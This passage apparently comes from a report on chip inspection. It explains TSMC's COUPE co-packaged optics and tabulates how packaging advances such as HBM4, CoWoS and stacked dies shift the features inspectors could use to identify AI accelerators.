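TSMC calls its version COUPE. According to Borecraft's *TSMC’s “COUPE” is the keyword from the 2026 Technology Forum* (2026), TSMC bonds an electrical chip to a photonic chip, which guides light through channels in the silicon, and places the pair beside a switch chip or GPU. A laser supplies steady light. For each data channel, a tiny silicon ring next to the light path turns bits into pulses by blocking or passing the light, depending on the voltage applied to the ring. At the other end, a light detector turns the pulses back into current.

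TSMC said in April 2026 that production of COUPE on a package substrate would begin that year. The company claims this design has twice the power efficiency and a tenth of the delay of a pluggable module.

A packaging plant that adopts co-packaged optics needs parts and skills that are new to most chip packaging:

- photonic dies, whose curved light channels look unlike ordinary wiring
- optical fibres and the connectors that hold them against the package
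- lasers, often in separate modules
- machines that align fibres to within about a micrometre, and testers that measure light

Orders for these parts could alert an inspector before the finished packages exist, but at first most of the orders will be for network switches. In 2024, Broadcom began delivering a version of its Tomahawk 5 switch with optics in the package. NVIDIA plans to use optics in its NVLink switches in 2028 to connect up to 1,152 GPU packages, according to *Nvidia demos Rubin Ultra tray with 1TB HBM4E*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. The optics would be in the switches, and the GPUs could keep their electrical links.

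If accelerators get optics, the number of channels would help distinguish them from switches. At 200 billion bits per second per channel, the H100's NVLink bandwidth would need 18 channels in each direction, while the Tomahawk 5 switch's capacity would need 256. HBM would also point to an accelerator. Smaller circuits that only have to reach the optical chip a few millimetres away could replace the large transceivers now visible along the processor's edge. The marker for fast links would then move from the processor wafer to the photonic wafer and the packaging plant.

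### Dates and stages

The first table lists changes already in commercial products or volume production.

| Change | Date | Marker affected | Where an inspector would now see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 with a foundry-made base die | 2026 (Samsung, SK hynix) | HBM: an earlier sign added | Foundry, on the base-die wafer |
| Directly bonded logic dies | 2023 (AMD) | Die area: partly hidden | Separate wafers, before bonding |
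| CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles | 2026 (TSMC) | Package size: strengthened | Packaging plant |
| Optics inside switch packages | 2024 (Broadcom) | Fast links: new parts, but on non-AI chips | Packaging plant |

The second covers plans and standards. The dates are the makers' own unless the table gives another source.

| Change | Date | Marker affected | Where an inspector would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
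| COUPE optics on a substrate | Production from 2026 (TSMC) | Fast links: moved off the processor die | Photonic wafer and packaging plant |
| SPHBM4 | Standard published July 2026, no adopter named | Interposer: removed; HBM: kept | Memory deliveries, at many more packaging plants |
| Custom HBM | Samples in 2027 (Samsung) | HBM interface on the processor: weakened | Foundry, on the custom base-die wafer |
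| CoWoS packages of 14 reticles | 2028 (TSMC) | Package size: strengthened | Packaging plant |
| Feynman, with stacked dies and custom HBM | 2028 (NVIDIA) | Die area and HBM interface: weakened | Separate wafers, before bonding |
| NVLink switches with optics | 2028 (according to Particle News) | Fast links: new parts, but on switches | Packaging plant |
| SoW-X | 2029, previously 2027 (TSMC) | Package size: strengthened | Packaging plant, one system per wafer |
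| Directly bonded HBM5 | 2029 to 2030 (Counterpoint's forecast) | HBM: little change from outside | Memory maker |
| Arithmetic in the base die | No date (Samsung, SK hynix) | Line between memory and processor: blurred | Foundry, in the base die's design file |
| zHBM | No date (Samsung) | HBM beside the processor and interposer: both removed | Logic and DRAM wafers, before bonding |
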